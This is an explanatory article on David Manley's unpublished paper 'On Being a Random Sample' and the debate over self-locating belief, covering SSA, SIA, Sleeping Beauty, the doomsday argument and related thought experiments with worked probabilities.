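# David Manley's "On Being a Random Sample" and the idea of reasoning as if you were a random observer

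## What the paper asks and the concepts it relies on

*On Being a Random Sample* (2019) is an unpublished paper by David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan. It is about how learning who you are, where you are, or what time it is should affect your beliefs about the world. One natural approach is to reason as if someone had picked you at random from a group of observers, such as all the people in a building or all the humans who ever live. Philosophers and cosmologists have used this random-sample heuristic in arguments about how long humanity will last and how large the universe is.

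The literature Manley addresses centres on three puzzles. In Sleeping Beauty, experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and flip a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" answer one third and "halfers" one half. In the second puzzle, Dr. Evil learns that he has an exact duplicate and has to ask whether he is the duplicate. The third is the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end soon, given your place in the order of human births.

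Manley wants a single rule for all evidence, whereas philosophers often argue from intuitions about one kind of case at a time. He examines three candidates that come from the random-sample heuristic, any of which would replace the standard rule for updating beliefs. All three give some strange results when applied to all evidence.

Manley's abstract ends with three options. One could refine the heuristic further, for instance by restricting one of the three rules, accept the strange results on the ground that a useful principle may fail in marginal cases, or reject the heuristic as "fatally flawed". Rejecting it would have larger consequences than it first seems, because people rely on the same idea in the simplest cases, where the answer looks obvious. The first two options keep some version of the heuristic, and the third would reject all the candidate rules together, so it would be a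 mistake to read the paper as a refutation of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who gave the heuristic its best-known formulation.

The paper has been a manuscript for years. Manley's curriculum vitae of June 2025 lists talks under this title at Oakland University in October 2016 and the University of Toronto in November 2016, but does not list the paper among his published or forthcoming articles. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, added the paper on 20 May 2019, which is why it is dated 2019, and shows no other version.

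Other philosophers have used it anyway. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, cite it as one of three overviews of the difficulties in this area. Jäger (2021), in *Immortal Beauty*, published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that thirders must accept surprisingly strong evidence for their own reincarnation in certain invented cases. Two of its footnotes cite Manley, one for the view that Beauty learns something new when she wakes. Thomas (2021) thanks Manley for discussion in a working paper on the doomsday argument. Carlsmith (2022) uses the manuscript most, in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that mostly follows Manley's set-up. Carlsmith lists the manuscript as "unpublished", with no date, but cites it by page, and those citations supply much of the framework behind the abstract.

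### Claims about the world and claims about you

A *de dicto* proposition is a claim about what the world is like, regardless of who you are in it, such as "the coin landed tails" or "the universe contains a trillion observers". A *de se* or self-locating proposition is a claim about who, where or when you are, such as "I am in room 7" or "it is Monday". You can know every *de dicto* truth and still not know some *de se* truths. Jäger recalls a case from the philosopher David Lewis in which a god knows everything about what the world is like, including which individuals inhabit it, but doesn't know which of them he is. Similarly, a god who knew every instant of history could still not know what time it is now.

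To keep track of both sorts of claim, philosophers use centered worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be. A centered world is a triple of a possible world, a person in that world and a time. Manley also calls this a "predicament", and other writers call it a "center". For example, a world that contains only Ann and Bob, each of whom lives for two days, yields four centered worlds: Ann on the first day, Ann on the second, and the same for Bob. "It rains on the second day" holds at all four or at none. "I am Ann" holds at two of them, and "I am Ann and this is the second day" holds at one. Unlike a de dicto proposition, a de se proposition can be true at some centered worlds within a possible world and false at others.

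### Why the standard rule runs into trouble

The standard rule is conditionalization. Start with a prior, the probability a hypothesis deserves before you count any of your evidence. (Nobody need ever have held such priors as actual beliefs. As Isaacs and colleagues point out, it is hard even to imagine a thinker with no opinion on whether there are any thinkers.) When you learn E, your new credence, or degree of belief, in a hypothesis H is

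P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

To update on evidence E, you rule out every possibility in which E is false and scale up the probabilities of the rest, in their old proportions, until they sum to 1. For two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, this multiplies their prior odds by P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂). If E is equally probable on both, the odds don't change.

Conditionalizing on E raises your credence in E to 1 by eliminating every possibility in which E is false. Later conditionalizing can't restore those possibilities, so your credence in E stays at 1. This does little harm with de dicto evidence, because if the coin landed tails on Monday, it will always be true that it landed tails on Monday. But "it is Monday" stops being true the next day. Someone who looks at a calendar on Monday and conditionalizes becomes certain that it is Monday, and further conditionalizing can't remove that certainty.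 On Tuesday they can't conditionalize on "it is Tuesday", because it has credence 0 and the formula would require dividing by zero.

Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) propose a repair in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*. On their view, a rational person returns to the same priors at every moment and conditionalizes them on her total evidence at that moment. "It is Monday" is not part of her evidence on Tuesday, so she stops being certain of it without needing a special rule. The same method handles forgetting.

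The formula does not supply the priors, which must now cover de se propositions as well. These include, for example, the proposition that you are Ann on the second day, which needs a probability before you have any evidence. Isaacs and colleagues instead assign priors only to de dicto propositions, then look for a rule that leads from those priors and your de se evidence to a final set of credences. Carlsmith, following Manley, also does not assume that conditionalizing is enough. You first conditionalize on the de dicto fact that *someone* has your evidence, then apply a further rule to account for the fact that *you* have it. Either way, the formula alone does not determine how probability is spread over the people you might be.

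### The hotel with red rooms

Dorr and Arntzenius give an everyday case against trying to avoid all this by ignoring de se evidence whenever the question is about the world at large. You and 20 friends have taken all 21 rooms of a hotel. You once read a description of the hotel but remember it badly, and you think it about equally likely that all but one of the rooms are red or that only one is. On arrival, everyone picks a room at random, and yours turns out to be red.

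Suppose you took your evidence to be the de dicto proposition "someone is in a red room". The hotel is full, so someone was bound to be in a red room whichever description you read. The proposition has probability 1 on both hypotheses and you learn nothing from it. "I am in a red room" is different:

| What you learn | Probability if 20 rooms are red | Probability if 1 room is red | Effect on the odds |
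|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is in a red room | 1 | 1 | None |
| I am in a red room | 20/21 | 1/21 | 20 to 1 for the mostly red hotel |

Starting from even odds, you should move to a credence of 20/21, or about 95%, that most of the rooms are red. This answer is very hard to deny. A guest who had the hotel to herself and picked a room at random would reach it too, and it would be odd if having friends in the other rooms, whose walls you have not seen, cancelled the evidence from your own.

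Some philosophers hold that only de dicto evidence bears on de dicto hypotheses. They reply that your evidence is that someone is in a red room with this exact pattern of light and shade, these sounds and these memories, which is much more specific than "someone is in a red room". If any given guest in a red room has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting that description, the chance that at least one guest fits it is about twenty in a million with twenty such guests, and one in a million with one. The ratio is again about 20 to 1, without any appeal to "I".

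Recovering the inference from de dicto evidence alone makes it depend entirely on details that seem irrelevant, such as the sounds in the corridor. The method also works only while the population is small. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine two theories of a vast but finite universe that differ over the value of a physical parameter. Observers all over this universe run the same fairly reliable experiment. On the first theory about 1 in 20 of them get the result 34.31, and on the second about 1 in 1,000 do. If you run the experiment and get 34.31, that surely favours the first theory, by a factor of about 50. But if the universe is big enough, someone with exactly your memories and surroundings almost certainly gets 34.31 on either theory, so the de dicto evidence hardly helps to decide between them. A cosmologist who used only de dicto evidence could not use observations to choose among theories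 of very large universes. This is the best reason to take de se evidence seriously, and it comes from ordinary science rather than from cases involving duplicates or memory erasure.

### Indifference and Dr. Evil

The hotel guests pick their rooms at random, so the chances are given, but often they are not. Elga made one such case famous in his 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil, in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, learns that there is now a duplicate of him who would see and remember everything that he does. Elga says Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil.

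The answer relies on a principle called Indifference. In the form Carlsmith adapts from Elga, two centered worlds deserve equal credence if they share a world and their subjects have the same evidence. If God has made ten exact copies of you and put one in each of ten numbered rooms, and you cannot see the number on yours, you should give each room 10% credence. It would be strange to give room 1 13% and room 2 52%.

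Indifference applies only within a world, and Elga uses this to separate two kinds of sceptical worry. You may think it very improbable that a demon deceives everybody, and Indifference gives you no reason to change your mind. But once Dr. Evil accepts that his world contains the duplicate, he can no longer dismiss the possibility that he is the duplicate as far-fetched.

Elga wrote of subjects who cannot tell their situations apart, but that relation is not transitive. If three rooms are painted in slightly different whites, you might be unable to tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but still be able to tell the first from the third. Carlsmith speaks of sameness of evidence for this reason, and refers readers to Manley for a more formal version meant to handle some of the difficulties, including those that arise when infinitely many people share your evidence.

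Some critics do not accept the principle however it is worded. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that it confuses risk with uncertainty. A credence of one half suits someone who knows a coin is fair much better than someone who has no idea how it is weighted. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) find Elga's argument circular, because one of its thought experiments relies on a claim that only someone who already accepted Indifference would grant. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes furthest and denies that reason ever compels you to assign purely self-locating credences in a particular way.

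Giving up Indifference creates its own problems, though. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, consider views on which you may favour some centered worlds over others. Such a bias would help against the worry that you are a Boltzmann brain, a short-lived observer produced by a random fluctuation of matter, but they find that it also leads to puzzles about when your credences should follow known chances. Indifference does little to settle the dispute between the random-sample rules, because it divides a world's probability among the people in it who share your evidence but leaves open how much probability each world should get.

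### Bostrom's statement of the heuristic

Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) goes further than Indifference, which covers only people who share your evidence. Under SSA, you think of yourself as "a random sample" of all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group from which you treat yourself as drawn. Many of them may have evidence quite unlike yours. Ćirković (2004), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, traces SSA to Bostrom's work of 1999 to 2002. A second version replaces observers with observer-moments, which are observers at particular times, so it treats "is it Monday or Tuesday?" the same way as "am I Ann or Bob?"

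SSA gives the right answer in the hotel case. If the reference class is the 21 guests, a random guest has a red room with probability 20/21 on one hypothesis and 1/21 on the other, so the odds are 20 to 1. Widening the class to every human being alive would not change this ratio, since the number of human beings is the same whatever colour the rooms are. The choice of class matters when the rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, as in the doomsday argument.

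The hotel is also an easy case because the guests really did choose their rooms at random, whereas nobody assigned you to your century or species by lottery. Bostrom says that SSA involves no such lottery, or "time-traveling stork" that delivers souls to bodies, and is only a way of setting credences. Carlsmith replies that we might then wonder why credences set this way would track the truth, and finds no answer in Bostrom.

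## Three ways to turn the idea into an updating rule

Manley does not name the three rules in the abstract. Two of them are almost certainly an exact version of SSA and a rival called the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), since later work cites pages 20 to 22 of the manuscript for both. The third is less certain, but it may be Compartmentalized Conditionalization, the leading rule on which the bare fact that *you* have your evidence never changes your opinion of what the world is like. Section 3 of the manuscript criticises views of this kind, and Isaacs and colleagues also treat SIA, SSA and Compartmentalized Conditionalization as the leading rules.

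### How each rule weighs a world

For any possible world w, let P(w) be its prior, N(w) the number of observers in it who have your evidence, and R(w) the number of observers in it who belong to your reference class. Each rule gives w a new weight:

| Rule | New weight of world w |
|---|---|
| SIA | P(w) × N(w) |
| SSA | P(w) × N(w) / R(w) |
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | P(w) if N(w) is at least 1, otherwise 0 |

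You scale the weights so they sum to 1. Then, under all three rules, you divide each world's share equally among the people in it who have your evidence, as Indifference requires.

Isaacs and colleagues illustrate the rules with three equally probable worlds. The first contains one person in a black room, the second contains one person in a white room, and the third contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room and know nothing else about where you are. Every rule discards the second world. SIA gives the third world double weight because two people there have your evidence, so your credences are 1/3 in the first world and 2/3 in the third. SSA weights each world by the share of its people who have your evidence, which is all of them in the first world and two thirds in the third, so your credences are 3/5 and 2/5. Compartmentalized Conditionalization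 gives each of the two remaining worlds a credence of 1/2.

A story about sampling can make these formulas easier to grasp, though using them doesn't require believing it. In the story for SSA, God picks a world, fills it with people, and then makes you a random member of the reference class. You would exist whichever world God picked, so your existence is not evidence for a large population. Your evidence favours worlds where a random member of the class is more likely to have it, and that probability is N(w)/R(w).

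SIA drops the assumption that you were going to exist. God now has a hat containing all the possible people who would have your evidence, and draws N(w) of them to put in world w. The more people God draws, the better your chance of being among them. This only works if the hat holds finitely many people, because with infinitely many, your chance of being drawn into any finite world is zero.

You can also picture SIA as a random draw from all the people you might be, weighted by how likely each is to exist. In Sleeping Beauty, the one heads awakening and the two tails awakenings are all equally likely to happen, so Beauty gives heads 1/3. But she now thinks tails is twice as probable as heads, so each tails awakening seems twice as likely to happen as the heads one. If she weighs them again on that basis, heads drops to 1/5, then to 1/9, and on toward zero. To prevent this, the rule has to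 allow only one round of weighing, based on the original priors, and the picture doesn't explain why.

SIA doesn't require deciding who belongs in the reference class. Some writers derive it from SSA in two steps. They first multiply each world's prior by R(w), reasoning that a bigger reference class gives you more chances to exist. They then multiply by N(w)/R(w), which cancels R(w) and leaves the prior multiplied by N(w).

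Compartmentalized Conditionalization can also be described in terms of sampling, though sampling plays only a small part in it. The rule amounts to SSA with the narrowest possible reference class, the people who have exactly your evidence. N(w) and R(w) are then equal, so the fraction is 1 in every world that contains anyone with your evidence. You are still a random sample, but the draw only bears on which of those people you are. Isaacs and colleagues explain that the rule's main motivation is the thought that purely self-locating information should not affect your opinion about the world at large.

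### Three fair coins

The differences are easiest to see when a fair coin determines how many people exist and what they are like. Suppose your only evidence is the information given in the case, and your reference class is everyone created.

In case A, heads creates one person and tails creates a million, all in identical rooms. You wake up in one of the rooms. On SIA the odds of heads to tails are 1 to 1,000,000. On SSA the odds stay even, because everybody has your evidence either way.

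In case B, ten people exist however the coin lands. On heads, one wears a red jacket and nine wear blue. On tails, all ten wear red. You see that yours is red. SIA compares the number of people in red, which is one on heads and ten on tails. SSA compares the proportion of the reference class in red, which is a tenth on heads and all of it on tails. Both give odds of 1 to 10 for heads against tails.

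In case C, if a coin lands heads, one person is created, wearing a red jacket. If it lands tails, a million people are created, one in a red jacket and 999,999 in blue. You see that your jacket is red. Under SIA, you weight each outcome by the number of people with your evidence, which is one either way. Under SSA, you weight it by the fraction of the reference class with your evidence, which is 1 for heads and one in a million for tails.

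Compartmentalized Conditionalization gives the same answer each time, because someone has your evidence whichever way the coin lands.

| Credence in heads | SIA | SSA | Compartmentalized Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one person or a million, and you see only a room | About 1 in a million | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B: one red jacket in ten or ten in ten, and yours is red | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| C: one person in red, or one in red and 999,999 in blue, and yours is red | 1/2 | All but about 1 in a million | 1/2 |

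Case B adds a coin to the hotel case. Seeing a red jacket should lower your confidence in heads from 1/2 to 1/11, for the same reason that a red room favoured the mostly red hotel, but Compartmentalized Conditionalization leaves it at 1/2. If the jacket is blue, the rule makes you certain of heads, since nobody wears blue on tails. Before the lights come on, you are 50% confident of heads and think there is a 45% chance that your jacket is blue. Under this rule, you therefore expect your confidence in heads to average 72.5% once the lights are on.

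Irrelevant details make the problem worse, because under Compartmentalized Conditionalization they can change your credences. Isaacs and colleagues imagine an even chance that there is one person in a black room or two people in separate black rooms. Everyone flips a fair coin and looks at it. Your credence that you are alone starts at 1/2 and drops to 2/5 after the flip, however the coin lands. It drops because the probability that someone gets your result is 1/2 if there is one person and 3/4 if there are two. After ten flips your credence would be very close to 1/3, which is the SIA answer. You could predict this change before the first flip, but under the rule you can't make it until you have seen a result that has no bearing on how many people there are.

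The philosopher Michael Titelbaum restricts the rule to cases where no possible world contains more than one observer with your evidence, an example of the first option in Manley's abstract. N(w) is then always 0 or 1, so the restricted rule agrees with SIA wherever it applies. It doesn't apply directly to case A, so Titelbaum looks for a similar case that meets the restriction. Suppose the rooms in case A are visibly numbered from one to a million, and on heads the only occupant gets a number at random. You see the number 7. Someone is certain to see 7 on tails, but the chance that anyone sees it on heads is one in a million, so you should be almost sure of tails. If the numbers make no difference to how confident you should be, SIA was right about case A without the numbers.

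Cases A and C are the same experiment with the lights off and then on, so before the lights come on in case C, you have exactly the evidence you have in case A. You then see a red jacket, which was certain on heads and had a one-in-a-million chance on tails, so ordinary updating multiplies the odds of heads by a million. If your credence in heads began at 1/2, you end up almost certain of heads, as on SSA. To end at 1/2, you must have begun almost certain of tails, as on SIA. You can assign heads 1/2 in both cases only by refusing to update on the jacket, which is what goes wrong in case B.

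Many people want to answer 1/2 in A, 1/11 in B and 1/2 in C. Each rule gives two of these answers. SIA differs in A, SSA in C, and Compartmentalized Conditionalization in B. A fourth rule could give all three only if it let you learn from the colour of your jacket in B but not in C, and it is hard to see what would justify that difference.

### Sleeping Beauty

Beauty's case has the same structure, with awakenings in place of people. Heads gives one awakening and tails gives two, and she cannot tell them apart. If the reference class is her awakenings during the experiment, her credence in heads should be:

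| Rule | When she wakes | After she learns that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Once she knows that it is Monday, only one awakening fits her evidence, whether the coin landed heads or tails. SIA therefore gives even odds. Under SSA, that awakening is the whole reference class if the coin landed heads and half of it if the coin landed tails, so the odds are 2 to 1 for heads.

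The SSA answer on Monday is awkward because the experimenters need not flip the coin until Monday evening. Beauty could be holding a coin that she knows is fair and has not been tossed, and still be 2/3 confident that it will land heads. David Lewis accepted this conclusion, but Barlow (2025) says in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* that nearly everyone who has written on the case since has found it unsatisfactory.

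SIA avoids that result but faces an older objection. Beauty gave heads 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew she would wake, so it is unclear what she learns on waking that should lower her credence to 1/3. A defender of SIA can reply that she should think of herself as this particular awakening, which might not have happened and was more likely to happen if the coin landed tails. Long-run frequencies don't settle the matter. If the experimenters repeat the experiment every week, the coin lands heads in half the weeks, but only a third of the awakenings happen in those weeks, and the dispute is over which fraction should guide her on a single occasion. Betting doesn't settle it either, because she bets twice if the coin lands tails and only once if it lands heads.

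Barlow, a mathematician, shows exactly where the intuitions collide. Let a be Beauty's credence on waking that the coin landed heads and it is Monday, b her credence in tails and Monday, and c her credence in tails and Tuesday. These sum to 1. Three principles each look reasonable:

- Indifference requires b = c, since the two tails awakenings are alike.
- Equivalent Information requires a = b. Suppose that someone outside the experiment phones her cell on Monday and tells her what day it is. Neither now knows anything relevant that the other doesn't, so they should agree about the coin, and the caller gives heads 1/2.
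- The Principal Principle, in the form Barlow uses, requires a = 1/2, the objective chance of heads.

The first two principles give 1/3 for each possibility, as SIA does. Indifference and the Principal Principle give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as SSA does. The last two principles make a and b each 1/2 and c 0, so Beauty would have to be certain on waking that it is Monday. No assignment satisfies all three principles. Barlow proves, under mild technical conditions, that they are compatible only when every possible outcome with observers has the same number of them. The hotel meets that condition, which is one reason it raises so few problems.

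Compartmentalized Conditionalization seems to avoid this problem, since Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday, and she can still think on waking that it might be Tuesday. But this requires giving up conditionalization. Beauty wakes with credences of 1/2 in heads, 1/4 in tails on Monday and 1/4 in tails on Tuesday, so ruling out Tuesday in the usual way would raise her credence in heads to 2/3. Instead, she goes back to her priors and starts again. Barlow finds that attempts to redefine conditional probability to permit this have undesirable mathematical properties.

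A case from the philosopher John Pittard, which Barlow analyses, raises another problem for SSA. Four people, A, B, C and D, go to sleep, and the experimenters choose one at random to be the "Waker". Three times in the night they wake the Waker together with one of the others, a different one each time, and afterwards erase both people's memories of it. A wakes and finds B beside her. By symmetry, each should think it 1/2 likely that she is the Waker, and SIA gives the same answer. But if A treats herself as a random sample of her own awakenings, she assigns probability 1/4 to being the Waker and 3/4 to B being the Waker. B, reasoning the same way, assigns 1/4 to herself and 3/4 to A. They will still disagree even if they tell each other everything they know.

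This is a serious problem for SSA with that reference class, though not with every reference class. If A counts everybody's awakenings, there are six whoever the Waker is, and if A or B is the Waker, exactly one of the six is an awakening of A beside B. SSA then gives 1/2 as well. So A's answer depends on whether she counts the other three people's awakenings, and the rule doesn't specify whether she should.

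Cian Dorr's variant of Sleeping Beauty makes a similar point and is one of the best arguments for 1/3. In it, the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but if it landed heads, they ring a bell an hour into Tuesday's awakening. Before the hour is up, she should give 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. If no bell rings, she rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday and gives 1/3 to each of the other three. SSA agrees if the extra awakening is in the reference class. Without that awakening, SSA returns to 1/2, even though in both versions Beauty knows she is not in it once an hour has passed without a bell.

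The argument also works with more than two days. Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty on a million days whether the coin lands heads or tails. On heads the bell rings every day but the first, and on tails it never rings. When she hears no bell, she should be almost certain of tails. If it makes no difference whether the awakenings with bells take place, she should be just as certain when heads means one awakening and tails means a million. This is case A, so the argument leads to the answer that most people find incredible.

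## The doomsday argument and the problems of self-sampling

In case C, someone in a red jacket who follows SSA becomes almost certain that the coin landed heads, because if it landed tails, nearly everyone wears blue. The doomsday argument, which comes from the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, applies the same reasoning to the human species, with an early place in history instead of a red jacket.

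### From a birth rank to a forecast

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, sets out the argument with round numbers. It has four premises:

1. The number of humans who ever live will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion.
2. Ordinary evidence about threats such as nuclear war makes you 5% confident of the smaller total and 95% confident of the larger.
3. Your birth rank, meaning your place in the order of human births, is about 60 billion.
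4. You should reason as if you were a random sample of all the humans who ever live, which is SSA with humanity as the reference class.

By the fourth premise, the probability of having exactly your rank is 1 in 100 billion if the smaller total is right and 1 in 100 trillion if the larger one is. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times as likely if the smaller total is right. The prior odds were 1 to 19, so the new odds are 1,000 to 19, and your credence in the smaller total rises from 5% to about 98%. Any rank within the first 100 billion gives the same ratio.

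Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, argues that you can still treat yourself as a random sample once you know where in history you are. He uses the example of an urn. A coin toss decides whether it holds one ball, numbered 1, or a hundred balls, numbered 1 to 100. You draw ball number 1. The ball is still a random draw after you read its number, and you should now be 100/101 confident that the urn held only one ball.

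The conclusion is also weaker than the argument's name suggests. As Bostrom points out, it concerns how many more people there will be, so it allows a small population to survive for a very long time. The argument also assumes that humans are the only observers. If the universe is full of other civilisations and they belong to your reference class, a larger human species makes it more likely that you would be human, which offsets the shift in probability towards fewer humans in total.

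SIA cancels the shift even if humans are alone in the universe. Before you consider your rank, SIA favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1, because that total includes 1,000 times as many people you might be. Learning your rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1.

| Stage | Odds of 100 billion to 100 trillion | Credence in 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| SSA, after learning your rank | 1,000 to 19 | About 98% |
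| SIA, before learning your rank | 1 to 19,000 | About 0.005% |
| SIA, after learning your rank | 1 to 19 | 5% |

The SIA formula gives the same answer in one step. Exactly one person has your rank whichever total is right, so the weights don't change.

### Adam, Eve and the coin not yet tossed

Some people accept the doomsday conclusion. Bostrom's Adam and Eve cases make this harder, because the same reasoning leads to stranger predictions. Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and a serpent tells them that they can sleep together without worrying about pregnancy. Suppose they know that the chance of conception is one half and that, if Eve conceives, their descendants will bring the total number of humans to 10 billion. If she doesn't conceive, a random human is certain to be one of the first two. If she does, the chance is only 1 in 5 billion. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference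 class, the odds against pregnancy are therefore 5 billion to 1.

In a second case, Adam wants a meal without hunting for it. He and Eve form a firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which ordinarily has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If the deer comes, there will only ever be two people. If it doesn't, there will be 10 billion. SSA multiplies the odds of a deer by 5 billion, so Adam should put the odds that one will appear at about 500,000 to 1. The trick seems to work on past events too. If the couple resolve to have a child unless the top card of a deck shuffled that morning is the queen of spades, they should expect to find the queen on top.

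Bostrom denies that SSA gives Adam magical powers. An outsider who knew the same de dicto facts, but was not in Adam's reference class, would still put the chance of a deer at 1 in 10,000. Adam's intention is a sign that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but it doesn't cause the deer to come. We know that billions of people came after Adam, so we can also say that if he had tried the scheme, almost certainly no deer would have come. Adam can't use that reasoning, because he doesn't know that any later people will exist. On Bostrom's account, Adam is rational but mistaken. Probabilistic reasoning always misleads some people in unusual positions, and Adam's position as one of the first two humans is extremely unusual.

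This defence answers the charge of magic but not the main complaint, that Adam shouldn't expect the deer. The same problem can arise for later humans. Bostrom imagines a future world government that faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. It resolves to build enough space colonies to multiply the human population enormously if any of them occurs. If it were certain to carry out the plan, and there were no other observers, people who followed SSA should expect the bursts not to happen. Bostrom thinks these conditions are very unlikely to hold, but calls the implications for Adam, Eve and others like them "deeply counterintuitive".

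In Carlsmith's version, which involves no future generations or plans, you are the only person in existence and you are wearing a red jacket. God is about to toss a fair coin. On heads he will create nobody else, and on tails he will create a million people in blue jackets. The calculation is the same as in case C, so SSA makes you almost certain of heads, even though the coin hasn't been tossed yet. SSA had already made Beauty 2/3 confident that a coin not yet tossed would land heads, and adding people can raise that figure as close to 1 as you like.

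Carlsmith regards this as worse than being overconfident about cosmology, because it means second-guessing a coin you know to be fair. Bostrom replies to a similar case by appealing to a standard exception to the Principal Principle, which is that you needn't match your credence to a known chance if you have further information that bears on the outcome. He counts your place in the order of births as such information. Chances summarise de dicto facts, so de se evidence can justify departing from them. This makes SSA consistent with the Principal Principle, but it is still just as hard to believe that your being alive before the toss is evidence of how the coin will land.

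### Narrowing the reference class

In all these cases, the bad result depends on counting people who will exist only if things turn out a certain way. Manley's first option is to restrict the rule, as Bostrom does in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. Bostrom applies self-sampling to observer-moments and lets the reference class vary between moments.

His example resembles case C. If a coin lands heads, a machine creates one observer with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, it creates only the one with the black beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. Each hour of each observer's life counts as one moment. If all these moments belong to one class, the moments at which someone knows he has a black beard make up half of the class on tails and a quarter on heads. An observer who sees that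 his beard is black should give heads a probability of 1/3.

Now suppose that such a moment is classed only with others of its kind. These moments make up the whole class whether the coin landed heads or tails, so his credence in heads stays at 1/2. Observers in the dark also assign heads a credence of 1/2.

The obvious objection, as with cases A and C, is that the man ought to update on what he sees when the lights come on. Bostrom replies that the man has also lost information, because he used to know "I am now in the dark" and that is no longer true. His new evidence is therefore not just his old evidence plus the colour of his beard, so he does not have to conditionalize on the colour.

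The same move blocks the doomsday argument. People living after the present dangers would know that humanity had survived them, so their situation is relevantly different from yours. If you leave them out of your reference class, its size no longer depends on how long humanity lasts, and being early is no evidence about how many people will ever live. The move blocks Adam's inference about the deer in the same way.

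Bostrom can't narrow the reference class to observer-moments with exactly your evidence. That would turn SSA into Compartmentalized Conditionalization, and measurements of the physical constants could no longer support one theory of a vast universe over another. The class must therefore include people who observe different things if ordinary science is to work, but it must leave some observers out to avoid the doomsday argument. Bostrom says that it should contain the moments that are "relevantly similar" to yours, and he suspects that the choice will always be partly subjective, like the choice of priors. He allows people to use the universal class if they accept the results, so he considers the doomsday argument inconclusive rather than refuted.

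Carlsmith objects that nothing explains why one reference class is right and another wrong. Suppose God creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads and ten humans on tails, and you find that you are human. Your credence in heads should be 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and 1/2 if they don't. Carlsmith grants that the comparison with priors helps a little, but he sees a serious drawback in adding a second subjective ingredient when nobody can say what it represents. The lost information is of a kind we lose every time a clock ticks, and losing it doesn't normally excuse us from updating on what we learn.

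SSA can also be sensitive to differences that seem irrelevant, as Dorr's version of Sleeping Beauty showed. Carlsmith adapts a pair of cases from Stuart Armstrong. In the first, God creates ten people in the dark, one in red and nine in blue. If a coin lands heads, he kills the nine, and if it lands tails, he kills the one. If you survive, you should be 10% confident that you are the one in red, because you had a 10% chance of wearing red and an even chance of surviving in either colour. In the second, God creates only the person in red on heads and only the nine in blue on tails. Under SSA, you should now be 50% confident that you are in red, though the only change is that the others never existed instead of dying before you were asked.

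Carlsmith's most damaging objection is that the restriction fails by Bostrom's own standards. In a variant of case C, a million people exist whichever way the coin lands. On heads they all wear red jackets, and on tails one wears red and the rest wear blue. You see that your jacket is red. Bostrom needs you to become almost certain of heads, because this is how observations favour one theory of a vast universe over another. But to keep your credence at 1/2 in case C, your reference class must contain only people who know that their jackets are red, and that class keeps your credence at 1/2 in the variant too. To get both answers, Bostrom would have to use a narrow class in case C and a wide one in the variant, although your own situation is the same in both.

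A forum post, *Is God's coin toss with equal numbers a counterexample to mrcSSA?*, replies that a narrow class can handle a case like this if it consists of the people who shared your evidence before you saw your jacket. That does make heads nearly certain. But applying the same policy to case C puts the million people in blue back in the class, which brings back the extreme result that the restriction was meant to remove.

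Mogensen is less troubled by reference classes in general. Any reasoning from frequencies has to sort events into classes, and there is often no obvious way to choose them. An insurer estimating a driver's risk, for example, could compare her with other drivers of her age, in her town or with her make of car. Mogensen argues that if this doesn't discredit insurance, it is hard to see why it should discredit the doomsday argument. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects SSA merely for needing a reference class, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's point that no single policy gives Bostrom the results he wants in both jacket cases. An insurer can also check which classification predicts accidents best, whereas nobody can observe a run of human histories to make the same check.

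### Replies that do not redraw the class

Mogensen's own reply is that your location "screens off" your birth rank, meaning that once you know your location, learning your rank has no further effect on the odds of doom. Before you learn your rank, you already know that you are here now, at a place and time that only you occupy. Somebody occupies that spot whether the human total is 100 billion or 100 trillion. Under SSA, a random human is 1,000 times more likely to be that person if the total is the smaller one, so your location already gives you all the evidence for doom that your rank could. Your location also places you before anyone who will exist only if the total is larger, and your exact rank adds nothing to that.

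This doesn't solve the problem on its own, because someone who follows SSA without SIA will still reach 98% from location alone. Mogensen uses SIA to cancel that shift, and screening off to show that the birth rank can't produce a second one.

Mogensen then argues that a similar argument survives. Many writers think we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet spread to other planets. If so, people alive now are unusually important, in the sense that their best available actions could make an enormous expected difference to the value of history. Suppose that 10 billion people live through this period and that nobody else is as important. They make up 10% of all humans if the total is 100 billion, and 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. A random human is again 1,000 times more likely to be this important if the total is small, so a 5% credence in the small total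 again rises to 98%. Mogensen holds that knowing you are here now doesn't tell you how important you are, so it can't screen off this evidence. SIA can't cancel this shift either, because it has already cancelled the one from your location.

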